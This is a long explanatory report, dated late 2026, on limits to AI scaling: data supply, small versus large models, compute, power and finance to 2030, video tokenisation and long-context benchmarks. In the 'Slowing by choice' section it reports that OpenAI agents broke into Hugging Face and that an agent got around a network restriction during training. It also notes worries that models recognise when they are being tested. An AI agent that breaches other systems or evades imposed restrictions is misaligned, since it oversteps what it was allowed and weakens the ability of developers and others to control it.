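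### Synthetic text, stricter filtering and private data

Models could easily produce enough text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were writing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which is not far from their estimate of the good text in Common Crawl. It is less clear whether training on this text helps. Models trained repeatedly on model output can lose the variety of human writing, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data had already caused problems for Orion. The results are best where a program can check the output, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic examples alone. Nobody has shown comparable results for ordinary prose, where there is no such check. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text and name it as one of the main open questions.

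The experiment is the strongest evidence for better filtering, since most of its twelvefold gain came from choosing text more carefully. Villalobos and colleagues had been skeptical because, in the studies they cite, selecting text helped less than tripling the amount of it. These findings may be compatible, because going from upvoted Reddit links to a modern filtered crawl is a much larger change than refining an already cleaned crawl, and small models gain the most. Strict filtering also uses up the supply faster. A developer who keeps only the best tenth has to train on it ten times to reach the original number of tokens, and by then repeats help much less.

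Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, which would delay the limit by about a year and a half. But training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy, the quality is probably lower, and the text belongs to competing companies. Paying people to write new text is even less practical at this scale. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that images and video would not be enough to prevent a shortage.

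### Have small models caught up?

If small models could match large ones, a shortage of text for giant models would matter much less. Sara Hooker, a member of the Stanford panel that described scaling as reaching its limits, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that this is already happening. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She credits techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation, and expects future gains to come from reasoning at inference, synthetic data and better interfaces. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and calls the results for performance on actual tasks "murky or inconsistent", a phrase quoted in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's essay on her argument.

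Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, plotted two years of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that a growing number of models above 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Some later evidence is consistent with her finding. According to *When will language models be good enough?*, many users report that, as coding agents, open models that run on modest consumer hardware are approaching the usefulness of the leading closed models of late 2025.

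But in both of her pairs the small model is newer, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with that of one or two years of better methods and data. It also counts parameters but not training text. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which for the 8-billion-parameter version is nearly 1,900 per parameter, almost a hundred times what Hoffmann's rule recommends. Small models of this kind need just as much text as models many times their size, so a shortage of good text would hurt them too.

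The best reply comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It uses scores for about 7,000 models, most of them open, to estimate the best performance at each level of pre-training compute. It takes the 98th percentile instead of the maximum to avoid freak results. This upper boundary rises steadily with compute, even though individual large models often do worse than smaller ones. A badly trained large model is therefore weak evidence of what its compute makes possible. On four of six tests the boundary hardly moved over time, so newer methods did not help models with the same compute do much better.

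The results for 13-billion-parameter models depend strongly on the subject. By the latest period in the data, the best of these models scored about 94% on the hardest level of a mathematics test but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge and where larger models kept their lead. Hooker is therefore largely right about competition-style mathematics, where post-training can teach a method, but mostly wrong about knowledge, which a small model has little room to store. The near-tie between small and large models in mathematics may be partly due to the test, since there is almost no room to improve on 94%. On the newest models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the mathematics boundary advanced mainly at the high-compute end.

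Retrieval could make up for some of the missing knowledge if the retrieved passages fit in the small model's context window and the model uses them correctly.

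## The training runs planned to 2030: chips, power, money and agreed limits

Four things could limit the size of training runs: text, electric power, the supply of chips, and the delays that arise when many chips work on one model. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates how large a run each would allow and concludes that about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is likely to be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2 by a similar factor. In late 2026, power and chips are at or ahead of that forecast. Money is more likely to end the growth, probably after 2028, and developers may choose to slow down before then.

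### The 2024 forecast

The largest training runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. The study compares this figure with the compute each limit would allow. It counts chips in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip at the time.

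| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest run it allows, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

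The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, the use of 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW. All US data centers together were using about 20 GW. Epoch AI therefore concluded that developers would probably hit the limit on power first, followed by the limit on chips.

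The delays matter because a training run has to finish each batch of text before it starts the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, forward and then back, and the chips exchange results along the way. This takes at least 120 microseconds per layer by one of the study's estimates. By Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 700 trillion parameters would need about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens, the batch size GPT-4 is rumored to have used. A nine-month run leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, which is enough for about 850 layers. A larger model would have more layers and need more batches, so it could not finish in time. The largest known run so far is xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is thousands of times smaller than even the low estimate of this limit.

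Distance between sites is also a fairly small problem. Each update requires signals to make two trips around an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop, which takes about 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run could still fit in 240 million updates. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. A single 2024 network switch would take about five seconds to pass on one update of a 16-trillion-parameter model, which caps the run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can raise that cap by laying more fiber and adding switches, which costs little compared with the chips. Training one model across several campuses is still uncommon in 2026, though developers have done it with models below the frontier.

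### Power and chips in late 2026

In November 2026 the data center that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle was the largest AI data center by power, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. San Diego, by comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overhead add roughly a fifth.

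New Carlisle has therefore reached the bottom of the forecast range for a single site about four years early. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, one would reach 5 GW, the top of the range, in late 2028.

The main concern in the 2024 study was the grid. New power plants in the United States waited about five years on average for a connection, transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and new transformers took up to two years to arrive. Developers have built data centers faster than those figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW, though some of these figures are developers' own projections. Projects can still run late. Epoch had expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW in February 2026, but in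 April the site had only about half the computing power planned for July. The sites that opened early may also have taken the power that was easiest to get, so they are weak evidence about how long the next ones will take.

Chip supply has grown about as fast as the study forecast. The forecast was for the number of chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year and their speed by 44%, so that each year would add 1.9 to 2.9 times as much computing power as the year before. Epoch AI now estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

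In 2024 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers had nearly sold out until 2026, and the packaging process that joins it to the processor. A serious shortage of either would slow the growth of total computing power sold, but that growth has held up. This check is indirect and doesn't show how much faster supply would have grown with more memory.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one laboratory can obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, including about 12 million that year if sales were growing 2.5-fold a year. Even if annual sales grew only 1.5-fold a year from then on, total sales would pass 160 million by the end of 2029.

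The largest single sites, however, will stop growing for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at one site has risen 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Colossus 2 raises that record to about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. Growth should then return to trend, as a site in Cedar Rapids reaches 3.5 million in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion reaches 3.7 million by January 2028.

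### From a gigawatt to a training run

The training compute that a cluster can deliver is:

training compute = (power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

For a 1 GW cluster of H100s running for 120 days:

1. An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of networking and cooling, so 1 GW supports about 588,000 of them.
2. Each can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which makes 1.2 × 10²¹ for the cluster.
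3. Training never reaches that peak. Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 72 days on chips that could have done about 10²⁶ at 16-bit precision, so its utilization was about 40%. At the same rate, the cluster delivers 4.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second.
4. There are about 10.4 million seconds in 120 days, so the run comes to about 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is about 200 times GPT-4's training compute and ten times Grok 4's. By Hoffmann's rule, a run that size would need about 130 trillion tokens, which is within the estimates for filtered web text. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so Colossus 2 could deliver about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 120 days with less than 1 GW for its computing equipment. It would reach 10²⁸, the bottom of the 2030 range for one site, in a little over four months.

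Several constraints keep developers from training runs this large. A data center may not work as a single training cluster, and several companies may share it, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor do with Colossus 2. A run also takes chips away from a laboratory's other work. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total capacity at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, so the 1 GW run would use about a third of it for four months.

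### Why runs will stop getting longer

Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Based on 38 leading language models, Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and accounts for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. It expects runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, a length they would reach around May 2027 on the current trend.

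The limit is economic. Once a developer starts a run, it is largely committed to the methods and chips of that date, while better ones keep appearing. Epoch estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold, or about fourfold for the two together. Suppose that a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can choose when to start. Starting earlier gives it more training time, and starting later gives it better methods and chips. For a run of T years, the effective compute is proportional to T × 4.05^(−T):

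| Length of run | Effective compute, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

The best length is 1/ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median estimate (range 6.1 to 14.2 months). The table shows a broad peak, so a one-year run wastes little, but a developer gains nothing by going beyond nine months. The date of the limit is just as uncertain, ranging from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress brings the limit forward. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the best length would be 5.7 months. OpenAI's loss record suggests that methods improved quickly in 2026, so the limit may already be shorter than nine months.

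Without the 1.4-fold contribution from longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, or about 2.9-fold if longer runs supplied a third of the growth. Over three years, it would grow 25- to 46-fold instead of 125-fold.

Developers could make up the difference by using more chips per run, either by building clusters faster or by linking several. But the world's supply of new computing power grows only about 2.5-fold a year, so a developer that wants its runs to grow faster has to take a larger share. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That share can rise three- to fivefold at most, so eventually the largest runs can grow no faster than chip production.

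### Whether spending can keep multiplying

The 2024 study put the cost of a cluster for a 2 × 10²⁹ run at hundreds of billions of dollars. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information, so a 6 GW cluster could cost up to $300 billion. Epoch estimates that New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. Four more doublings would raise the cost of a site like New Carlisle to $560 billion in 2030. If the cost instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which spending on training runs was rising in 2024, it would reach about $1.4 trillion.

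Money is already harder to find. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026 Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share of 0.7%. Three more doublings would take it above 11%, and it is hard to imagine companies investing that much without enormous returns.

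Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the leading laboratories plan projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. For the longer term, it argues that the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labor, so investing trillions makes sense if AI can replace a substantial part of it. That argument depends on AI replacing labor widely and soon enough to repay the investors, and the spending does not prove that it will. Owen's *What will AI look like in 2030* (2025), also for Epoch, likewise judges that developers could overcome the limits on data, power and investment on current trends.

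### Two forecasts of when growth slows

A forum forecast written before GPT-5 came out gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of chips used to train leading models would slow significantly right after GPT-5. It assumed 250,000 chips and 250 megawatts for GPT-5. Another tenfold step would need about 2.5 gigawatts, and if that took four years to build, the number of chips would grow only about 1.8-fold a year. The step after that would need about 25 gigawatts and take longer still. In the meantime, most gains would come from better software, along with more compute used at inference and training spread over several sites. The forecast's author later added that the claim was probably wrong, because developers could already train across data centers.

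The forecast correctly predicted that laboratories would turn to better software and longer reasoning, but it was less accurate about why. GPT-5 was smaller than expected mainly because post-training was a cheaper way to improve it. The first gigawatt sites were running by 2026.

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI compute who had criticized that forecast, expects pre-training compute to grow steadily until about 2028. In his view, scaling seemed to stop at the end of 2024 because the models on sale had still been trained on 2023 clusters. He thinks Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, were the first models to benefit clearly from larger pre-training runs, and guesses that they took 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute. He expects models trained on 2 GW systems and released between 2028 and 2030 to take about 900 times GPT-4's compute. That is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of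 the 2024 study's estimate of what would be feasible by 2030.

The sites now planned are large enough for this. By the formula above, Hyperion's 3.7 million H100 equivalents would deliver about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 120 days. The cost also fits Nesov's estimates of $5 billion to $7 billion for the training systems of 2024 and $35 billion to $45 billion for those of 2026. It is less certain that developers will use this capacity for pre-training. Sam McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models used only a small fraction of what the largest clusters could deliver. As long as better methods and reinforcement learning bring more per dollar than larger pre-training runs, the largest run may be much smaller than the clusters allow.

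Nesov expects pre-training growth to slow after about 2028 unless some AI company earns around a trillion dollars a year. He thinks a company could well earn that much, but even then he expects only one more increase as large as those that came every two years from 2022 to 2026. That increase might not come until the mid-2030s, because chip factories would need years to expand. Both forecasts imply that growth must slow, but they differ on whether construction or revenue determines when. The evidence since 2024 favors revenue as the deciding factor.

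### Slowing by choice

In 2026 OpenAI also held back training that it had the chips to run. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September an agent got around a network restriction during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

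Short pauses have little effect on the growth of compute. A developer whose compute grows threefold a year would miss about 10% growth by pausing for a month. A lasting slowdown would need an agreement among developers.

Jakub Pachocki proposed, in the post that published OpenAI's loss record, that developers commit to a common limit based on log-perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (checking the reasoning that a model writes out for signs of bad behavior). Further limits would follow. OpenAI expects that, as the loss falls further, current auditing methods will work less well and models will more often recognize when someone is testing them.

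A limit on loss would capture gains from getting more out of each FLOP, which a limit on compute would miss. Those gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration, according to a METR employee quoted by thezvi. A common limit on loss would affect developers unequally, though. Microsoft's base model, at 0.819 on OpenAI's test, could improve for some time before reaching a limit set near OpenAI's level.

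The most detailed assessment so far is *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The paper considers a simple version of the proposal, in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support this version but think other ways of slowing down would work better.

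They worry, among other things, that a company could cheat by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, and since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its log-perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones may be hard to tell from ordinary engineering choices, such as using a new tokenizer or training the model to predict several tokens at once. They conclude that auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

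The larger problem is an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused under the cap. Researchers would keep finding better methods but couldn't use them in a large run. If methods improved threefold a year and a company's compute also grew threefold a year, the company could train with nine times as much effective compute after one year as when the cap began, and 81 times after two. If the cap then ended, or if the company broke it, most of the delayed progress could arrive at once. Someone could also steal or leak the methods, which would help developers outside the agreement.

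Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary delay is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, if companies moved chips from research to other work, they could later move them back. Lifting a cap gradually would reduce the jump. They would most like to add a limit on pre-training research itself.

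The proposed cap does not limit post-training, which reduces the overhang but weakens the slowdown. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Such a system could build more capable models despite the cap. If base models restrict what reinforcement learning can achieve, as small experiments suggest, the cap would slow progress more than Larsen and colleagues fear.

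Larsen and colleagues make their support conditional on a reasonable third party judging whether companies have kept to the limit, but Pachocki's post does not name one. It is also unclear who would join. Hindustan Times singles out Anthropic, which is now publicly traded, and the developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to "pace the frontier". But thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

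## Image and video models: data needs and hour-long video

Some researchers hope that images and video can make up for a shortage of good text. In experiments, models trained on images follow scaling laws much like those for text, but they need a lot of varied visual data, and adding it to the training mix can make them slightly worse at text. Video also takes up far more of the context window than text. At Google's published rates, an hour of video can use a million tokens. In independent tests, models answer questions about long videos much less accurately than questions about short ones.

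### How pictures and video become tokens

A color image 256 pixels square consists of 196,608 numbers, too many for a model to read one by one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a separate network to replace each block of 8 by 8 pixels with one entry from a list of 8,192. This turns the image into a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 tokens, which the model can predict one after another, like words. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) cut images of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and fed each square directly to the model, which makes 256 tokens per image. Smaller squares preserve more detail, but halving their sides quadruples the number of tokens.

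A video is a series of such images plus sound. According to Google's developer guide, Gemini models take one frame per second by default and use 66 tokens per frame at low resolution or 258 at high resolution, plus 32 tokens per second for sound. The last row of the table, included for comparison, assumes speech at 150 words a minute and 1.4 tokens per word.

| What the model receives | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Length that fits in a million tokens |
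|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution frames and sound | 290 | 1,044,000 | 57 minutes |
| Low-resolution frames and sound | 98 | 352,800 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| The same, with a frame every two seconds | 65 | 234,000 | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| Sound only | 32 | 115,200 | 8 hours 41 minutes |
| Transcript of the speech | 3.5 | 12,600 | 79 hours |

Google rounds the first two rates to 300 and 100 tokens per second, because it also adds time stamps, and says a million-token window holds up to one hour of video at the first rate or three hours at the second. The window holds a little less in practice, since it must also fit the question, the reasoning and the answer. Even the high-resolution setting leaves out most of the frames. If the model received every frame from a camera recording 30 frames per second, a million tokens would cover about two minutes.

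### Whether models learn from images as they learn from text

Henighan and colleagues found in 2020 that scaling laws of the same form described models of text, images, video and mathematics. They did not settle how well a single model performs when trained on large amounts of several kinds of data.

Aghajanyan and colleagues ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech and images, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. The kinds scaled at very different rates. By their fits, ten times as many parameters remove 57% of the loss that comes from the model's limited size for code, but only 26% for images. For a model trained half on one kind of data and half on another, they proposed:

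loss on the pair = average of the two separate losses − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms are the penalty for making them share a limited model and limited training. That penalty shrinks with scale, so a small model does worse on a mixture than two separate models would, but a large enough one does better. For speech and text, the formula predicted the crossover at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate models. This is good evidence because the prediction came first, but it covers only one pair of data types, and the model had fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's rule recommends 20.

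Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how many examples of a thing a model needs. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, such as particular kinds of fish, and counted the training images that both showed each concept and named it in the caption. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models that either match images to captions or generate images from text. Performance rose linearly as the number of examples grew exponentially. With invented numbers, if 1,000 pictures of a fish give 30% accuracy and 10,000 give 40%, then 50% takes 100,000. The trend remained after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests.

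Diminishing returns of this kind are normal in scaling and do not imply a hard limit. The uneven distribution of examples is more worrying. Most concepts are rare, and collections built in different ways contain much the same mix, so another crawl of the web mostly adds more pictures of common things. However, the study compares concepts within a model and does not measure how a larger model would perform with the same pictures. Today's leading models are also trained on trillions of words, which may teach them something about objects that rarely appear in their training images.

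Later work mostly supports the view that images scale like text. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch on text, captioned images and web pages that combine the two. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.049, compared with −0.048 for GPT-3, so ten times the compute cut loss by 10 to 11% in both cases. Their formula also predicted the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters, larger than any they had used to fit the formula. They tested only small images and sequences of about a thousand tokens.

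Results are mixed on whether training on images makes a model worse at text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same text plus 520 billion visual tokens. Adding raw video did not hurt the model's text predictions and may have helped slightly. Adding captioned images made the predictions a little worse, and Tong and colleagues suspect the captions, which don't read like ordinary prose. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reported 268 experiments in which text and images interfered with each other, images interfered strongly with audio, and audio hardly affected either. The images in those experiments had captions, so the two results may be compatible.

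Khandelwal and colleagues also found that repeating images is much less useful than repeating text, where about four passes are nearly as good as new data. Five passes over 5 billion image tokens did worse than one pass over about 15 billion different ones, and passes beyond the second added very little. A developer short of images can therefore make up less of the shortfall by repeating them. Tong and colleagues conclude that vision needs considerably more data than language.

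*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) studies models that learn images after text. It finds that earlier training on text counts almost fully toward learning documents that mix text and images, but almost not at all toward learning captions. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that abilities requiring both image and text do not appear until the number of matched image-text examples passes a threshold.

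Adding raw video to a text model's training data therefore seems to do little harm, but video looks like a poor replacement for text. In Tong's experiments, models needed captioned images to understand pictures well, and Villalobos and colleagues had already estimated that images and video would not prevent a data shortage. The models in these studies are very small by current standards, and most of the work is on still images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) says its findings on still images should carry over to video, but leaves the question open.

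### Finding a moment in hours of footage

Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, saying it could take in an hour of video at once, and demonstrated it on a 44-minute silent film starring Buster Keaton. Google's technical report that year described a test in which the model found a single frame with a line of text planted in about ten and a half hours of footage. This was strong evidence that the model could reach any part of a very long input, but a frame of text that resembles nothing around it is easy to find, like a sentence planted in a long document.

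Later benchmarks contain harder questions. LongVideoBench's validation set has 1,337 questions about videos up to an hour long, and *HIMMEL* (2026), a paper on a video encoding method, breaks down scores on the benchmark by video length. *Video-HolmesV2* (2026) tests reasoning about videos as long as feature films. *OmniCompass* (2026) includes a grounding task, in which the model must locate what a question refers to, and *Moment-Video* (2026) has questions about events that last only a moment.

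| Benchmark | Model | Shorter videos | Longer videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | GPT-5.4 | 87.3% (8 to 15 seconds) | 64.7% (10 to 60 minutes) |
| LongVideoBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 85.7% (8 to 15 seconds) | 63.3% (10 to 60 minutes) |
| *Video-HolmesV2* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% (10 to 20 minutes) | 66.5% (60 to 150 minutes) |
| *OmniCompass*, grounding | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.8% (under 90 seconds) | 21.0% (5 minutes or more) |
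| *Moment-Video* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% (5 to 10 seconds) | 4.8% (over 3 minutes) |

Scores are lower on longer videos in every case, but length may not be the only cause. *OmniCompass* notes that its long and short videos also differ in content and in the size of what the model has to find. The last score in the table is weak evidence, since 4.8% is what one correct answer out of 21 would give, and *Moment-Video* treats its longest groups as indicative only. Most of these models are no longer Google's newest, but Gemini 3.8 Flash is recent, and all ten models that *OmniCompass* compared did worse on long videos than on short ones. A larger model does not reliably help. In *Video-HolmesV2*, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL led on shorter videos but did worse than the smaller versions on those lasting hours.

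*Perception Test 2025* (2026) describes a contest with 59 multiple-choice questions about seven recordings of walks, each an hour or longer. Humans scored 99.6% and the best entry scored 78.0%, while guessing gives about 20%. The two leading entries had Gemini 2.5 Pro caption short segments and then reasoned over the captions, rather than simply giving the model the whole recording.

### What the model never sees

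Some errors occur because the sampled frames miss an event, however well the model uses its window. If software takes a frame every s seconds, an event that lasts d seconds appears in one with probability d/s, as long as d is smaller than s. A half-second event therefore has a 50% chance at Gemini's default rate of one frame per second. Long-video tests often sample far less densely. With 256 frames spread over an hour, the frames are about 14 seconds apart, and the chance falls below 4%. Google warns that the default rate can miss details in fast action and lets developers raise it, but a higher rate fills the window sooner.

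Subtitles can compensate for missing visual information. *DataVista* (2026) tested 19 models on videos that present data, with and without subtitles. Without subtitles, GPT-5 scored 8.9 points lower on videos longer than nine minutes than on videos of up to three minutes. With subtitles, the gap shrank to 1.4 points. But subtitles added only 0.3 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the longest videos.

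A good score on a long video may show only that the model can follow the speech. *VideoAtlas* (2026) stretched two benchmarks to ten hours and tested a method that relies on captions alone. The method's accuracy fell by 0.3 points on the benchmark with subtitle tracks and by 28.2 points on the one without.

### Searching the video instead of loading it

The simplest remedy is to send the model less data by lowering the resolution, using fewer frames or sending only the relevant clip. This saves tokens but loses detail, and clipping works only if someone already knows where to look. Since September 2026 Google has offered another way. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) reports that the model can search the transcript, sound and frames itself, load only the parts that seem relevant and inspect them at whatever frame rate it needs. It reports up to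 88% fewer tokens, up to 66% lower cost and up to 7% higher accuracy, though these are the seller's best cases. A 90-minute lecture takes about 540,000 tokens at low resolution, and an 88% cut would leave about 65,000.

Google's guide now recommends starting with this mode, particularly for long videos, and keeps the older one mainly for clips under five minutes. This is a notable change, since Google introduced its million-token window partly with the promise of hour-long video.

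*VideoAtlas* provides some independent support. Its method lets a model start with an overview of a video and then look at details. Using this method, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% on the ordinary version of one benchmark, slightly below the 74.5% it scored when given the video directly. On the ten-hour version, it still scored 70.1% with the method, using about 307,000 tokens per question. Loading ten hours of video at low resolution would take about 3.6 million tokens, more than three times the model's context window. On the benchmark without subtitles, accuracy dropped by 7.1 points to 69.1%.

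For even longer footage, developers can build an index first. *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes a system that records people, objects and their relations in a graph, then searches the graph along with frames and transcripts. On EgoLifeQA, a set of questions about days of footage from wearable cameras, it answered 50.7% correctly, using 571,000 tokens and almost three minutes per question. A version with keyword search got 43.9% with 172,000 tokens. For videos under an hour, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 256 frames was still better than the index. Unlike with a full window, whoever builds an index must also decide what to record before anyone has asked the question.

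### Which uses depend on it

Meetings depend least on long video because most of what people want from a recorded meeting is in the speech. At 12,600 tokens an hour, transcripts of a 40-hour working week would fill about half of a million-token window. A model needs frames only to read slides or identify who was in the room.

One security or broadcast camera produces about 8.6 million tokens a day at low resolution. No current context window holds that much, so the system has to search the footage. Doshi and Lučić list this kind of search among the uses of Google's new mode, along with counting objects, spotting anomalies and editing video automatically.

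Medical and industrial videos are long and contain brief, important events. A three-hour operation is slightly too long for a million-token window even at low resolution, and a slip that lasts half a second may fall between two frames. Sampling the video again at a higher frame rate solves this only if the model has already identified the right minute, so a system that reviews surgery or an assembly line needs another signal, such as a sensor reading or a staff note, to locate the event.

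The problem is hardest for robots. An eight-hour shift comes to about 2.9 million tokens of video at low resolution, so a robot has to keep a compressed memory without knowing what it will be asked later. That memory may leave out a detail someone needs, such as where the keys were. The closest test discussed here is EgoLifeQA's set of questions about wearable-camera video, and the indexing system answered about half of them correctly.

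## ATLAS: a test of 26 models from 8,000 to a million tokens

Researchers have measured models' loss of accuracy on long inputs more thoroughly for text than for video. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on eight abilities with inputs of up to a million tokens. The best models lost about a tenth of their overall score when the range of lengths grew from up to 128,000 tokens to up to a million, and the average model lost about a quarter. Scores on some individual abilities fell much further. How much of its window a model can use also depends on how many mistakes the user will accept. On one test, GPT-5.4, which has a million-token window, has an effective length of 64,000 tokens by a strict standard and about 512,000 by a lenient one.

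### How advertised windows grew

In late 2022, GPT-3.5 had a window of 4,096 tokens, or a few pages, as Alderson recalls in *Why Claude's new 1M context length is a big deal*. Google reached a million tokens about 14 months later. The table lists the main steps since then.

| Date | Developer and model | Advertised length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million, later 2 million |
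| March 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 1 million |
| April 2025 | Meta, Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
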